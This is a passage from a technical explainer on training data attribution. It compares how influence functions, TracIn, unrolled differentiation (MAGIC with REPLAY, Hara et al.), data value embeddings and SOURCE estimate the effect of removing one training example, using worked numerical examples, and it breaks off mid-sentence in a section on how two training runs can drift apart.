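Subtracting $\eta_t H_t\delta_t$ from $\delta_t$ at each step is the same as multiplying $\delta_t$ by $I - \eta_t H_t$, so the sum and the product agree. TracIn computes only the first sum, so for the 4 in the one-epoch run it omits the 0.75 that brings the total from −1.5 to −0.75.

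### One backward pass for all the examples

Carrying a separate $\delta_t$ through the run for every training example would take about as much work as retraining without each one. Hara and colleagues avoid this by choosing the output first. To estimate the change in $f$, we need only the dot product $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\delta_T$, and we can work it out from the other end:

1. During training, save the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step.
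2. Afterwards, set $u = \nabla f(\theta_T)$ and give every training example a score of zero.
3. Starting from the last step, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$ to the score of each example $z$ in the batch.
4. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$, go back one step and repeat from 3.

In the one-epoch toy run, with $\theta$ itself as the output, $u$ starts at 1. The 9 gets a score of −3.25, and $u$ halves to 0.5. The 4 gets $-1.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$, $u$ halves again, and the 2 gets −0.25. A single backward pass gives all three effects. Computing $H_t u$ takes little memory because it is the gradient of the dot product between $u$ and the batch gradient, so the full Hessian is never formed.

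Hara and colleagues tested the method on random sets of 200 training examples drawn from census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. The sets were small enough that they could retrain without each example in turn. They measured agreement between the estimated and true values with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 to 1. For logistic regression, the average tau was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. For a small neural network, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. The true values were dot products between the validation gradient and the actual change in parameters, so the results support the recursion but don't show that such a dot product predicts the change in loss.

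Saving the parameters at every step takes a lot of storage. In a larger experiment, Hara and colleagues trained a network for 20 epochs on 50,000 MNIST images in batches of 64, which means storing about 15,600 copies of the parameters. They also tried retracing only the last epoch, which needs about 780.

The shortcut leaves out the first 19 epochs, so it estimates the effect of skipping an example in the last epoch only. Like the influence function, it can therefore give a score near zero to an example that the model learned early and now fits well.

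Hara and colleagues nonetheless conclude that one epoch is enough in practice. They removed the images that each version of the method ranked as most harmful, then retrained. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the full method significantly reduced test errors when they removed between 10 and 1,000 images, and the shortcut did so for 10 to 100. But in their main comparison, they retrained on all the images for 19 epochs and left out the chosen ones only in the last epoch, which is the change the shortcut estimates. This is good evidence that the shortcut can help clean a data set, but weaker evidence that it can estimate the effect of removing an example from the whole run.

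### Exact unrolling in MAGIC

The recursion above works only for plain SGD. Adam also keeps running averages from one step to the next, and removing an example changes them too. If $g_t$ is the batch gradient, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, Adam's update is

$$\begin{aligned}
m_{t+1} &= \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\\
v_{t+1} &= \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\\
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \epsilon}.
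\end{aligned}$$

The averages $m$ and $v$ are called the first and second moments. With $\beta_1 = 0.95$, about 36% of an example's contribution to $m$ remains 20 steps later. Its contribution to $v$ also changes the length of later steps, including steps on unrelated examples. Schioppa and colleagues sketch the solution of differentiating the parameters and the optimiser's other variables together.

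MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, treats all the variables that pass from one training step to the next as a single state $s_t$. For SGD the state is just $\theta_t$, and for Adam it is $(\theta_t, m_t, v_t)$. Each example $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, and a training step is a function $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$. MAGIC computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each $w_i$. This is a metagradient, a derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training.

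The calculation runs backwards through training, as in Hara and colleagues' algorithm. It starts from $a_T = \nabla f(s_T)$, and then at each step from the last to the first it computes

$$\text{contribution to } \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\big[h_t(s_t,w)^\top a_{t+1}\big], \qquad a_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial s_t}\big[h_t(s_t,w)^\top a_{t+1}\big].$$

The vector $a_t$ describes how a small change in the state at step $t$ would affect the final output. For SGD it is the same as $u$. Adding up the contributions gives $F'(1)$ for each example, and the estimated LOO effect is $-F'(1)$. Ordinary automatic differentiation software can compute both derivatives, so a new optimiser doesn't need its own hand-derived formula. The derivative is exact, but the estimate is still a linear approximation to the effect of deletion. One backward pass gives estimates for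 every training example, but for only one output.

### Recomputing states with REPLAY

A backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. Differentiating the whole run as one calculation would require storing the intermediate results of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small network on MNIST. Storing one state per step takes much less space, but still too much for a large model.

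Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. Saving every second state, for example, halves the storage and adds half a training run of computation. REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could work as follows:

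1. Train the model and save the state at the start of each block of 100 steps.
2. Load the state at step 900, train again to the end, and save every tenth state.
3. Load the state at step 990, train again, and save all of the last ten states.
4. Run the backward calculation through those ten steps and delete their states.
5. Do the same for steps 980 to 989, and continue block by block to the start of the run.

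With $T$ steps and blocks split into $k$ parts, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training about $1 + \log_k T$ times. In the example, $k$ is 10, so it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and does about four training runs' worth of computation. Choosing $k = 2$ would reduce this to about 20 states but increase the computation to about 11 runs. Engstrom and colleagues report that the algorithm can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

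REPLAY requires deterministic training because replaying a step must produce exactly the same state as before. The batch order and all random choices must be fixed, including any random changes to the training images.

### What unrolling assumes

Unrolling doesn't require the model to have converged or the loss to have a unique optimum. It differentiates the run that actually took place, wherever that run stopped. In return, it relies on four assumptions about the run and the removal:

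1. The run is on record, and a computer can reproduce it. We need the initial state, the batches, the learning rates and the other random choices. A few checkpoints are enough for REPLAY only because the rest of this record makes it possible to recompute the states between them.
2. Each update is differentiable. An update already contains the gradient of the loss, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. The output $f$ must be differentiable too.
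3. The trained model responds smoothly when an example's weight changes. Every individual step can be differentiable while the whole run still reacts erratically.
4. The removal is small enough for a first-order expansion. The changes in both the parameters and the output must be close to linear.

The 9 in the one-epoch toy run shows how the last assumption can fail. Removing it moves $\theta$ from 5.75 to 2.5, and the recursion predicts this change exactly. With the squared distance from 5 as the test loss, the slope at 5.75 is 1.5, so the estimated effect is $1.5 \times (-3.25) = -4.875$. But the loss actually rises by 5.6875. It falls as $\theta$ moves from 5.75 to 5, then rises as $\theta$ continues to 2.5. Calculating the loss at the estimated new parameters would avoid the error, but the backward algorithms compute only dot products, not the new parameters.

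One example in a large data set usually has a far smaller effect than the 9, so the approximation should be more accurate for single deletions than for group deletions. Ilyas and Engstrom find that MAGIC's predictions get worse as they remove a larger share of the data, and they attribute this to the curvature of the output as a function of the weights.

General guarantees are weak. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated parameters that grows exponentially with $\sqrt T$, even though they assume a learning rate that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the temporal dependence of influence, prove a bound that doesn't grow with $T$. They assume that curvature falls during training and that the learning rate at step $t$ is $C/\sqrt{tT}$, with $C$ constant. These learning rates add up to about $2C$ however long the run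 is, so a longer run takes smaller steps without moving the model much further. The bound therefore doesn't apply to longer training at the same learning rate.

### Making training smooth

Ilyas and Engstrom's doubling test checks the smoothness condition. Let $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ be the change in the output after increasing one example's weight by $\varepsilon$ and retraining. If training is smooth, $\Delta(2\varepsilon)$ should be about $2\Delta(\varepsilon)$. For example, training passes the test if weight increases of 0.01 and 0.02 change the loss by 0.003 and 0.006, but fails if the changes are 0.003 and −0.004.

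Engstrom and colleagues turn the same idea into a measurement that takes three training runs: one with the original data, one with a small change of size $h$, and one with a change of $2h$ in the same direction. In this notation, their measure is

$$S = \frac{\lvert \Delta(2h) - 2\Delta(h)\rvert}{h^2},$$

so it is zero when the doubling test holds exactly. The value depends on the chosen output and is hard to interpret, since nothing tells us whether 200 is large. They therefore use a second measure that looks at the parameters. It checks whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, counts 1 for yes and −1 for no, and takes an average weighted by how far each parameter moves overall. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 0.5 to 0.2, the score is $(2 - 0.2)/2.2$, or about 0.82. A score of 1 means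 that every parameter keeps moving in the same direction.

Engstrom and colleagues report that the metagradients they computed through standard training routines were often infinite. They tried different ways of training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and found several changes that made training smoother:

- a wider network;
- batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, placed before the activation functions instead of after them;
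- a smaller scale for the network's final outputs.

These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The smoothness score also strongly predicted how well metagradients could guide changes to the training data. However, this experiment changed the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than example weights, and it tested only one random direction for each routine. A good score is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model responds smoothly to the removal of each example.

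For the language models they trained with Adam, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small positive constant inside the square root of $v$. The slope of $\sqrt v$ is infinite at zero, so a parameter with tiny gradients could otherwise make the metagradient extremely large. They also found that a simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial model. MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of anything the model learned during those steps. If a book appears both during and after them, for example, the estimate covers only the later appearances.

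Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a smooth version of a training routine can take work. Developers also have to do this before training, because if they retrain an existing model that used a non-smooth routine, they get a different model, and MAGIC's estimates describe the retrained one.

### Removing an example at one step

MAGIC and the algorithm of Hara and colleagues start from a chosen output, so every new test question requires another backward pass. Wang and colleagues reverse the order of the calculation to avoid this. They ask what would happen if an example were missing from one particular step $t$ but present everywhere else. Their data value embedding is the estimated change in the final parameters,

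$$E_t(z) = \eta_t\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

with the factors in the same order as before. Here $H_k$ is the sum of the Hessians in batch $k$, because they add up the losses in a batch where Hara and colleagues average them. The estimated effect on any test example is the dot product of $E_t(z)$ with the test gradient at the final model. Adding the embeddings from every step that used $z$ estimates its full same-run effect. In a run with only one epoch, a single embedding is enough.

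Computing such a long product of matrices for a language model would be far too much work, so Wang and colleagues make several approximations beyond the first-order expansion:

1. They replace each example's Hessian with the outer product of its gradient with itself.
2. They use random projection to shorten the gradients, to a dimension of 1,024 in their efficiency test on a language model.
3. They treat the layers of the network as independent.
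4. They use the formula for SGD even when Adam trained the model.

With the outer-product approximation, they can compute the embeddings backwards from the last step:

$$E_t(z) = \eta_t\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t) - \eta_t\sum_{k>t}\;\sum_{z_j\in B_k}\big[\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_k)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\big]\,E_k(z_j).$$

The second term reduces an example's influence when later examples have similar gradients. In the paper's example, an early text about quantum computing therefore matters less if many similar texts follow it.

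The outer product, which Wang and colleagues call a Gauss-Newton approximation, can differ greatly from the Gauss-Newton matrix described earlier. Suppose a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The curvature of its loss with respect to its output is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, while the squared gradient is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1, the curvature is still 0.09, but the squared gradient is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The two match on average when the labels occur as often as the model predicts, so the approximation is more reliable for a large batch and a well-calibrated model than for one surprising example.

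Wang and colleagues' method normally saves gradient information at every step. For a developer who has only checkpoints, they suggest treating the training between consecutive checkpoints as a single step. This requires the same kind of information as TracInCP, but it still accounts for how later training changes an earlier example's effect.

One experiment compared the embeddings' estimates with the effects measured by retraining a small network on a tenth of MNIST, for 100 random training examples. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, both when an example was removed from only the last epoch and when it was removed from every epoch. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the measured effects, and they give the same score in both cases because they cannot distinguish between an example's uses in different epochs. The experiment used plain SGD and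 full gradients without random projection, so it supports the basic formula but does not test all the approximations that the method needs for language models.

### When in training an example matters

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to study how data's influence depends on when the model sees it in training. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model, on 1% of the Pile. The estimated influence on the final model was very high for the first batches, then stayed low for a long period before rising gradually until the end. They suggest that the first batches matter because early gradients are large and set the model's general direction. Data from the middle of training has smaller gradients, and later data has plenty of time to replace its effect. Data near the end has little training after it that could do the same.

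The curve shows each batch's score divided by its learning rate, so it doesn't directly show how much removing each batch would change the model. Training experiments gave some support for the pattern. Wang and colleagues selected batches whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of a validation set. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the initial phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the full improvement. These results show that good data is especially useful at certain times, but the experiments didn't test the estimated effect of any single example.

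Timing can also affect which examples rank highest. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used a training passage about a military video game as its own test example. The passage itself scored highest after the second and third epochs, but after the first, a passage about the history of war ranked above it. They explain that the model had seen the video game passage during the low-influence period, so later training had reduced its effect. This is plausible, but the approximations could also have changed the order, and Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model without either passage to check.

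## When do the two approaches give the same answer?

Influence functions and unrolling both estimate the slope of an output with respect to one training example's weight. Influence functions use the final model, while unrolling uses every step of the run. The two estimates agree if training has stayed near a minimum for long enough that the earlier steps no longer matter. TracIn agrees with unrolling when training is so short, or the curvature so low, that later steps hardly change the effects of earlier ones.

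### A geometric series

Suppose a run has settled near a minimum, so that the Hessian $H$ and the gradient $g$ of the example $z$ no longer change from step to step. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that every step uses all $n$ examples and the same learning rate $\eta$. Leaving $z$ out of one step changes the parameters by $\eta g/n$, and in the unrolled recursion each later step multiplies that change by $I - \eta H$. Over $T$ steps, the changes add up to

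$$\delta_T = \frac{\eta}{n}\Big[I + (I-\eta H) + (I-\eta H)^2 + \dots + (I-\eta H)^{T-1}\Big]\,g.$$

The bracket is a geometric series. If we multiply it by $\eta H$, which is the same as $I - (I - \eta H)$, all the middle terms cancel. Dividing by $\eta H$ again gives

$$\delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\Big[I - (I-\eta H)^T\Big]H^{-1}g.$$

Along a direction of curvature $c$, the matrix power $(I-\eta H)^T$ equals $(1-\eta c)^T$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows if $c$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$. The remaining term is $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$, the influence function's estimate of the change in parameters.

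The upper limit on $c$ adds no new restriction, because if the curvature exceeded $2/\eta$, each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last and the run would never have settled there. The lower limit does matter. In a flat direction, every term of the series is the same, so the sum grows in proportion to $T$ unless $g$ is zero in that direction. With negative curvature, the sum grows exponentially.

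The steps before the run settled had different gradients and Hessians, but the later factors shrink their contributions too. This shrinking is slowest in the flattest directions. For SGD with random batches, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar limit under extra conditions.

The same series appeared earlier in LiSSA, the iterative solver for inverse-Hessian products. Leaving aside damping and sampling noise, LiSSA's iterations sum the same terms as unrolling at a fixed point, with $1/\sigma$ in place of the learning rate. Stopping either LiSSA or training early leaves the flat directions not fully converged. This is an error in computing the influence function when it happens in LiSSA, but in training it is a real property of the model, which unrolling includes and the exact influence function does not.

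### When TracIn approximates unrolling

In the series above, TracIn replaces every factor $I - \eta H$ with $I$, which gives $\eta T g/n$. This barely changes the result when $\eta T c$, the total learning rate times the curvature, is much less than 1, because the product of the factors then stays close to 1 until the end of training.

The product $\eta T c$ determines how far each estimate is from unrolling. If the gradient is constant and each step is small, the ratios along a direction of curvature $c$ are:

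| $\eta T c$ | TracIn ÷ unrolling | Influence function ÷ unrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The curvature of a neural network's loss varies widely across directions, so every row of this table can apply within a single run. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, $\eta T$ is 100. The influence function matches unrolling along a direction of curvature 1, while TracIn matches unrolling along a direction of curvature 0.0001.

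TracIn also needs the test gradient to stay nearly the same throughout training. Bae and colleagues describe the fast version of Hydra, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021. Like TracIn, it sets every Hessian to zero, but it uses the test gradient of the final model. It therefore needs only the first condition, although it requires the parameters at every step.

### A worked example

Take three training examples, $y = 0$, 1 and 5, with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ on each. The average loss has a gradient of $\theta - 2$ and a curvature of 1. Gradient descent on all three examples, starting at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 2 at each step, so

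$$\theta_T = 2\,(1 - 0.9^T).$$

Now remove the 5 but keep dividing by 3, which is the same as setting its weight to zero. The gradient becomes $(2\theta - 1)/3$ and the curvature falls to $2/3$. The minimum moves to 0.5, and the run follows

$$\theta'_T = \tfrac12\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^T\right).$$

The output is $\theta$ itself, so the true effect is $\theta'_T - \theta_T$, and the test gradient is always 1. Leaving the 5 out of step $t$ changes $\theta$ immediately by $\tfrac{0.1}{3}(\theta_t - 5)$, which works out as $-0.1 - \tfrac{1}{15}0.9^t$. TracIn adds these changes up. Unrolling first multiplies each one by 0.9 for every later step. The influence function divides the final gradient of the 5 by $n$ and by the curvature. This gives

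$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TracIn} &= -0.1\,T - \tfrac23\,(1 - 0.9^T),\\
\text{unrolling} &= -(1 - 0.9^T) - \tfrac{T}{15}\,0.9^{T-1},\\
\text{influence function} &= \tfrac13(\theta_T - 5) = -1 - \tfrac23\,0.9^T.
\end{aligned}$$

| Steps | $\theta$ with the 5 | $\theta$ without it | True effect | Unrolling | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −1.60 | −0.17 |
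| 2 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.31 | −1.54 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.25 | −1.05 | −0.91 | −1.23 | −1.43 |
| 30 | 1.92 | 0.44 | −1.48 | −1.05 | −1.03 | −3.64 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −10.67 |

After 100 steps, unrolling and the influence function agree to two decimal places, but both give only two-thirds of the true effect. This is the first-order error from earlier, a factor of $(n-1)/n$ for a mean. To see how it arises in unrolling, compare the exact difference $\delta_t$ between the two runs:

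$$\delta_{t+1} = \tfrac{14}{15}\,\delta_t + \tfrac{0.1}{3}(\theta_t - 5).$$

Unrolling uses a factor of 0.9 instead of $\tfrac{14}{15}$ because it keeps the curvature of the 5 in the Hessian. Over a long run, the series sums to 10 with a factor of 0.9 and to 15 with $\tfrac{14}{15}$, so unrolling's estimate is two-thirds of the correct value.

After ten steps, the problem with the influence function is instead that training has not converged. At $\theta = 1.30$ the gradient of the 5 is −3.70, while at the minimum it would be −3. The formula also applies the full inverse curvature, although ten terms of the series add up to only 65% of it. The resulting estimate is 17% too large, while the estimate from unrolling is 14% too small.

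The influence function does this well only because its two errors partly cancel. Stopping training early makes the estimate too large, and using a first-order approximation makes it too small. After 13 steps, the estimate happens to be within about 2% of the true effect. With more data, the errors no longer cancel. If the training set held a thousand copies of each number and we removed a single 5, unrolling would be almost exact after ten steps, while the influence function's estimate would be about 35% too large.

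TracIn is exact after one step and about 4% too large after two, but its error then grows without limit. Near the minimum, the other two examples pull $\theta$ down as hard as the 5 pulls it up, so the model stops moving. The gradient of the 5 stays at −3, however, so every further step adds another −0.1 to the score. Doubling the length of a converged run would nearly double this score without changing the model.

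The output in the table is $\theta$, which has a constant gradient, so the table cannot show the effect of a changing test gradient. Suppose instead that the output is the test loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and training lasts one step. Removing the 5 reduces the loss from 0.02 to about 0.0006. TracIn's score is zero because the test gradient is zero at the starting point. Unrolling uses the test gradient after the step and gives −0.033, which has the right sign but is too large in magnitude. TracIn can therefore be inaccurate even when $\eta T c$ is small.

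### Agreement on a wrong answer

The influence function and unrolling can agree and still both be wrong. As before, only one example $z$ affects the parameter $\theta_2$, which training moves from 0 to 3. The loss on $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta_2 - 3)^2$. Without $z$, $\theta_2$ would stay at 0, so the true effect of removing $z$ approaches −3 as training continues.

As before, the influence function gives zero at the minimum. Unrolling is more accurate early in training, but its estimate also approaches zero as training continues. If $x = \eta T/n$ and the steps are small, $\theta_2$ reaches $3(1 - e^{-x})$, while the unrolled estimate of the effect of removing $z$ is $-3x\,e^{-x}$. At $x = 1$ the true effect is −1.90 and the estimate is −1.10. At $x = 5$ the true effect is −2.98 and the estimate is −0.10.

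The cause is the same as in the table, but more extreme, because $z$ supplies all of the curvature in the direction of $\theta_2$, whereas the 5 supplied a third of the curvature. Halving the weight of $z$ would slow the movement towards 3 without changing where it ends, so the slope at full weight gives almost no information about the effect of removing $z$ entirely.

TracIn, with $\theta_2$ as the output, gives exactly the right answer here. Every change in $\theta_2$ came from a step on $z$, and without $z$ no curvature remains to shrink the difference, so the correct factors are 1. When an example is the only source of something the model has learned, then, unrolling can fail and a simple sum can succeed. In a real network, a direction like $\theta_2$ usually also has some curvature from other examples, so we can't rely on TracIn being right.

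### How SOURCE replaces the steps with segments

Exact unrolling needs all the training states, or a way to recompute them, whereas the geometric series needs only one Hessian and one gradient for a whole stretch of training. Bae and colleagues use the series in SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation). SOURCE cuts the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stationary within each, meaning that their averages do not change from step to step.

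SOURCE has a slightly different target from MAGIC, which estimates the same-run effect. SOURCE keeps the initial parameters fixed and averages over the random choice of batches, so it estimates only part of the average effect. Averaging SOURCE scores from several runs can also account for different initialisations.

Let $m_k$ be the number of times $z$ occurs in batch $k$, let $b$ be the batch size, and let $J_{k+1:e}$ be the product of the factors $I - \eta H$ from step $k+1$ up to step $e$. Segment $\ell$ begins at step $T_{\ell-1}$ and ends just before step $T_\ell$, so it contains $K_\ell = T_\ell - T_{\ell-1}$ steps. We need two quantities for it:

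$$S_\ell = J_{T_{\ell-1}:T_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \sum_{k=T_{\ell-1}}^{T_\ell-1}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,m_k\,J_{k+1:T_\ell}\,g_k.$$

The vector $r_\ell$ is the change in parameters from leaving $z$ out of segment $\ell$, measured at the end of that segment. The matrix $S_\ell$ converts a change that exists at the start of the segment into the change that remains at its end. With $L$ segments, the unrolled estimate is exactly

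$$\delta_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L\,S_{L-1}\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,r_\ell.$$

So far this only regroups the terms. The derivation then goes through four steps:

1. Treat the segments as statistically independent, so that the average of each product is the product of the averages.
2. Within a segment, replace the Hessians, gradients and learning rates with their averages $\bar H_\ell$, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar\eta_\ell$, and treat different steps as independent.
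3. Replace $m_k$ with its average $b/n$, since the batches are random draws from $n$ examples.
4. Sum the geometric series, and replace $(I - \bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell}$ with the matrix exponential $\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell)$. Along a direction of curvature $c$, this just means replacing $(1-\bar\eta_\ell c)^{K_\ell}$ with $e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell c}$, which is accurate when each step is small.

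The results are

$$\bar S_\ell = \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell), \qquad \bar r_\ell = \frac1n\Big[I - \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)\Big]\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell,$$

and the estimated effect is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell.$$

(In Bae and colleagues' own formula for the total derivative, the factor $1/n$ appears both inside $\bar r_\ell$ and in front of the sum. It should count only once, and for a single data set it doesn't affect the ranking.)

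### The two limits and the meaning of damping

Along a direction of curvature $c$, a segment multiplies the average gradient, divided by $n$, by

$$F(c) = \frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K c}}{c}.$$

In a network's steep directions, where $\bar\eta K c$ is large, the exponential is close to zero and $F(c)$ approaches $1/c$, as in the influence function. In its flat directions, where $\bar\eta K c$ is small, $e^{-\bar\eta K c}$ is about $1 - \bar\eta K c$, so $F(c)$ approaches $\bar\eta K$, the total learning rate. The segment then adds up gradients without shrinking them, as TracIn does.

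Bae and colleagues point out that $F(c)$ behaves much like $1/(c + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$. The two functions have the same limits and differ most at intermediate values of $c$. At $c = \lambda$, for example, $F(c)$ is $0.63/c$ and the damped inverse is $0.5/c$. If we replace $F(c)$ with the damped inverse and use a single segment, SOURCE becomes a damped influence function, except that it uses the average Hessian and gradient instead of the final ones.

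Here the length of training also determines the damping constant $\lambda$, which users of influence functions usually choose by hand. The common value of 0.001 corresponds to a total learning rate of 1,000, for example 100,000 steps at 0.01. A run of 1,000 steps at the same learning rate would need a damping constant of 0.1. A large damping constant can therefore be correct for a short run, because the parameters have not had time to move far along the flat directions.

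For optimisers such as Adam, Bae and colleagues multiply each gradient by a matrix $P$ that rescales the steps, and treat $P$ as constant within a segment. The damping term becomes $\lambda P^{-1}$, so it is stronger for parameters that take smaller steps. Unlike MAGIC, SOURCE does not account for how removing an example would change Adam's running averages. For SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, Bae and colleagues divide the learning rate by $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, repeated steps in one direction add up to ten times the nominal length.

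### What SOURCE assumes instead of convergence

In the example with 0, 1 and 5, the curvature is always 1, but the gradient of the 5 changes from −5 to −3 during training. We can therefore see what averaging the gradient does. Treating the first ten steps as one segment, the average gradient is −4.30, and SOURCE gives

$$\tfrac13\,(1 - e^{-1})\,(-4.30) = -0.91.$$

This estimate matches exact unrolling to two decimal places, partly by luck, because two errors partly cancel. Averaging the gradient makes the estimate slightly too large, and the exponential makes it slightly too small.

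With one segment covering 100 steps, SOURCE gives −1.07 instead of −1.00 because the average gradient still includes the large gradients from the start of training, whose effects have disappeared. Two segments of 50 steps give −1.00, because the factor $\bar S_2 = e^{-5}$ removes nearly all of the first segment's contribution. Neither version corrects the first-order error, so both remain far from the true −1.50.

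SOURCE thus replaces the assumption that training has converged with assumptions about how the run varies. Each segment's average gradient and Hessian must describe the whole segment well, which is unlikely for a long segment early in training. In the error bound discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues assume that curvature stays below a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, because loss surfaces often become flatter around a minimum. If curvature fell as fast as that limit, it would halve between steps 100 and 400 but fall by only 1.5% between steps 10,000 and 10,300. Early segments may therefore need to be shorter, whereas Bae and colleagues divide their ordinary runs into three equal parts. More segments make the approximation more accurate but take more computation and memory.

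The independence assumption is not literally true either. Even if batches are drawn independently, the parameters change little from one step to the next, so neighbouring steps have similar gradients and Hessians. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that SOURCE does not account for these correlations.

In practice, even the averages are estimates. Bae and colleagues usually save six checkpoints and average the gradients and curvature over the checkpoints in each segment. They use the EK-FAC approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix because it gives the directions and their curvatures, which make the exponential easy to compute. Negative curvature could make the exponential extremely large. The Gauss-Newton matrix has none, so the calculation is stable, but it misses any real growth of an example's effect along directions that curve downwards.

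SOURCE requires only the segment in which the model trained on an example and the length of that segment, not the exact time. It therefore cannot distinguish an example's use at the start of a segment from its use at the end, whereas the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues can.

When training converges, the extra information should make little difference. Bae and colleagues found that, on a linear model, the gap in accuracy between SOURCE and influence functions narrowed with more epochs, as the geometric series predicts.

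### Training in two stages

Developers often train a model on one data set and then continue training it on another. For example, a language model might first learn from a broad collection of text and then from a smaller set of legal documents. Someone may want to know how an example from the first stage affects the final model.

The final model alone isn't enough to answer this. Suppose stage one is the 100-step run on 0, 1 and 5, which ends at 2. Stage two then trains on 3 and 5 for ten steps with the same learning rate and ends at 3.30. The number 5 appears in both stages, and we can remove either copy. As before, removing a copy doesn't change the divisor.

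Without the copy in stage one, stage two starts at 0.5 instead of 2. Each step of stage two multiplies this difference by 0.9, so it shrinks from −1.50 to −0.52. Without the copy in stage two, the model starts that stage at 2 but moves towards 3 instead of 4, and the final difference is −0.90. For SOURCE, we treat each stage as one segment and average the gradient over all its steps.

| Copy of the 5 removed | True effect | Unrolling | SOURCE | Influence function |
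|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | −0.52 | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Stage two | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −0.34 |

The influence function must give the two copies the same score, whatever the solver or damping. They have the same gradient at the final model, and the usual method combines all five examples into one data set with one Hessian. Combining the data also assumes that the final model is optimal for both data sets together. That optimum is 2.8, the mean of the five numbers, but the model has moved past it towards the examples in stage two. In neural networks, Bae and colleagues link this problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse on the old data.

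The −0.34 for stage one looks reasonable beside the other estimates only because of the length of stage two. If stage two lasted 50 steps, the true effects would be −0.01 for the first copy and −1.07 for the second, while the influence function would give −0.20 for both.

SOURCE separates the stages by making each one a segment, or several. For an example from stage one, with $n_1$ examples in that stage, the estimated change in the final parameters is

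$$\bar S_2\,\bar r_1 = \exp(-\bar\eta_2K_2\bar H_2)\;\frac{1}{n_1}\Big[I - \exp(-\bar\eta_1K_1\bar H_1)\Big]\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1.$$

If stage one had converged, we could estimate $\bar r_1$ by calculating an influence function at its final checkpoint. But we would still need $\bar S_2$ to know how much of the change remains after stage two. If stage two has a total learning rate of 10, a change along a direction where the loss on the second data set has curvature 1 shrinks to 0.005% of its original size, while 90% of a change along a direction of curvature 0.01 remains. Training on legal documents can therefore erase an early example's effect on the parameters that matter for legal text, while leaving its effect on unrelated abilities almost intact.

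## Can one example's effect be predicted across a long, random training run?

An estimate based on a slope is useful only if the model trained without the example stays close to the original. Over a long run, training can push two almost identical models far apart. A separate problem is that changing the random seed can affect the model much more than removing one example does.

### How far two runs can drift apart

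Schioppa and colleagues compare two SGD runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches. The second run trains on a slightly different loss, such as one that changes a single example's weight by $\varepsilon$. They assume that both runs stay in a bounded region where the change alters each gradient by at most $C\varepsilon$, and where the gradients at any two points differ by at most $A$ times the distance between the points. $A$ therefore limits how strongly the loss can curve, upwards or downwards.

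If $d_t$ is the distance between the two runs before step $t$, then

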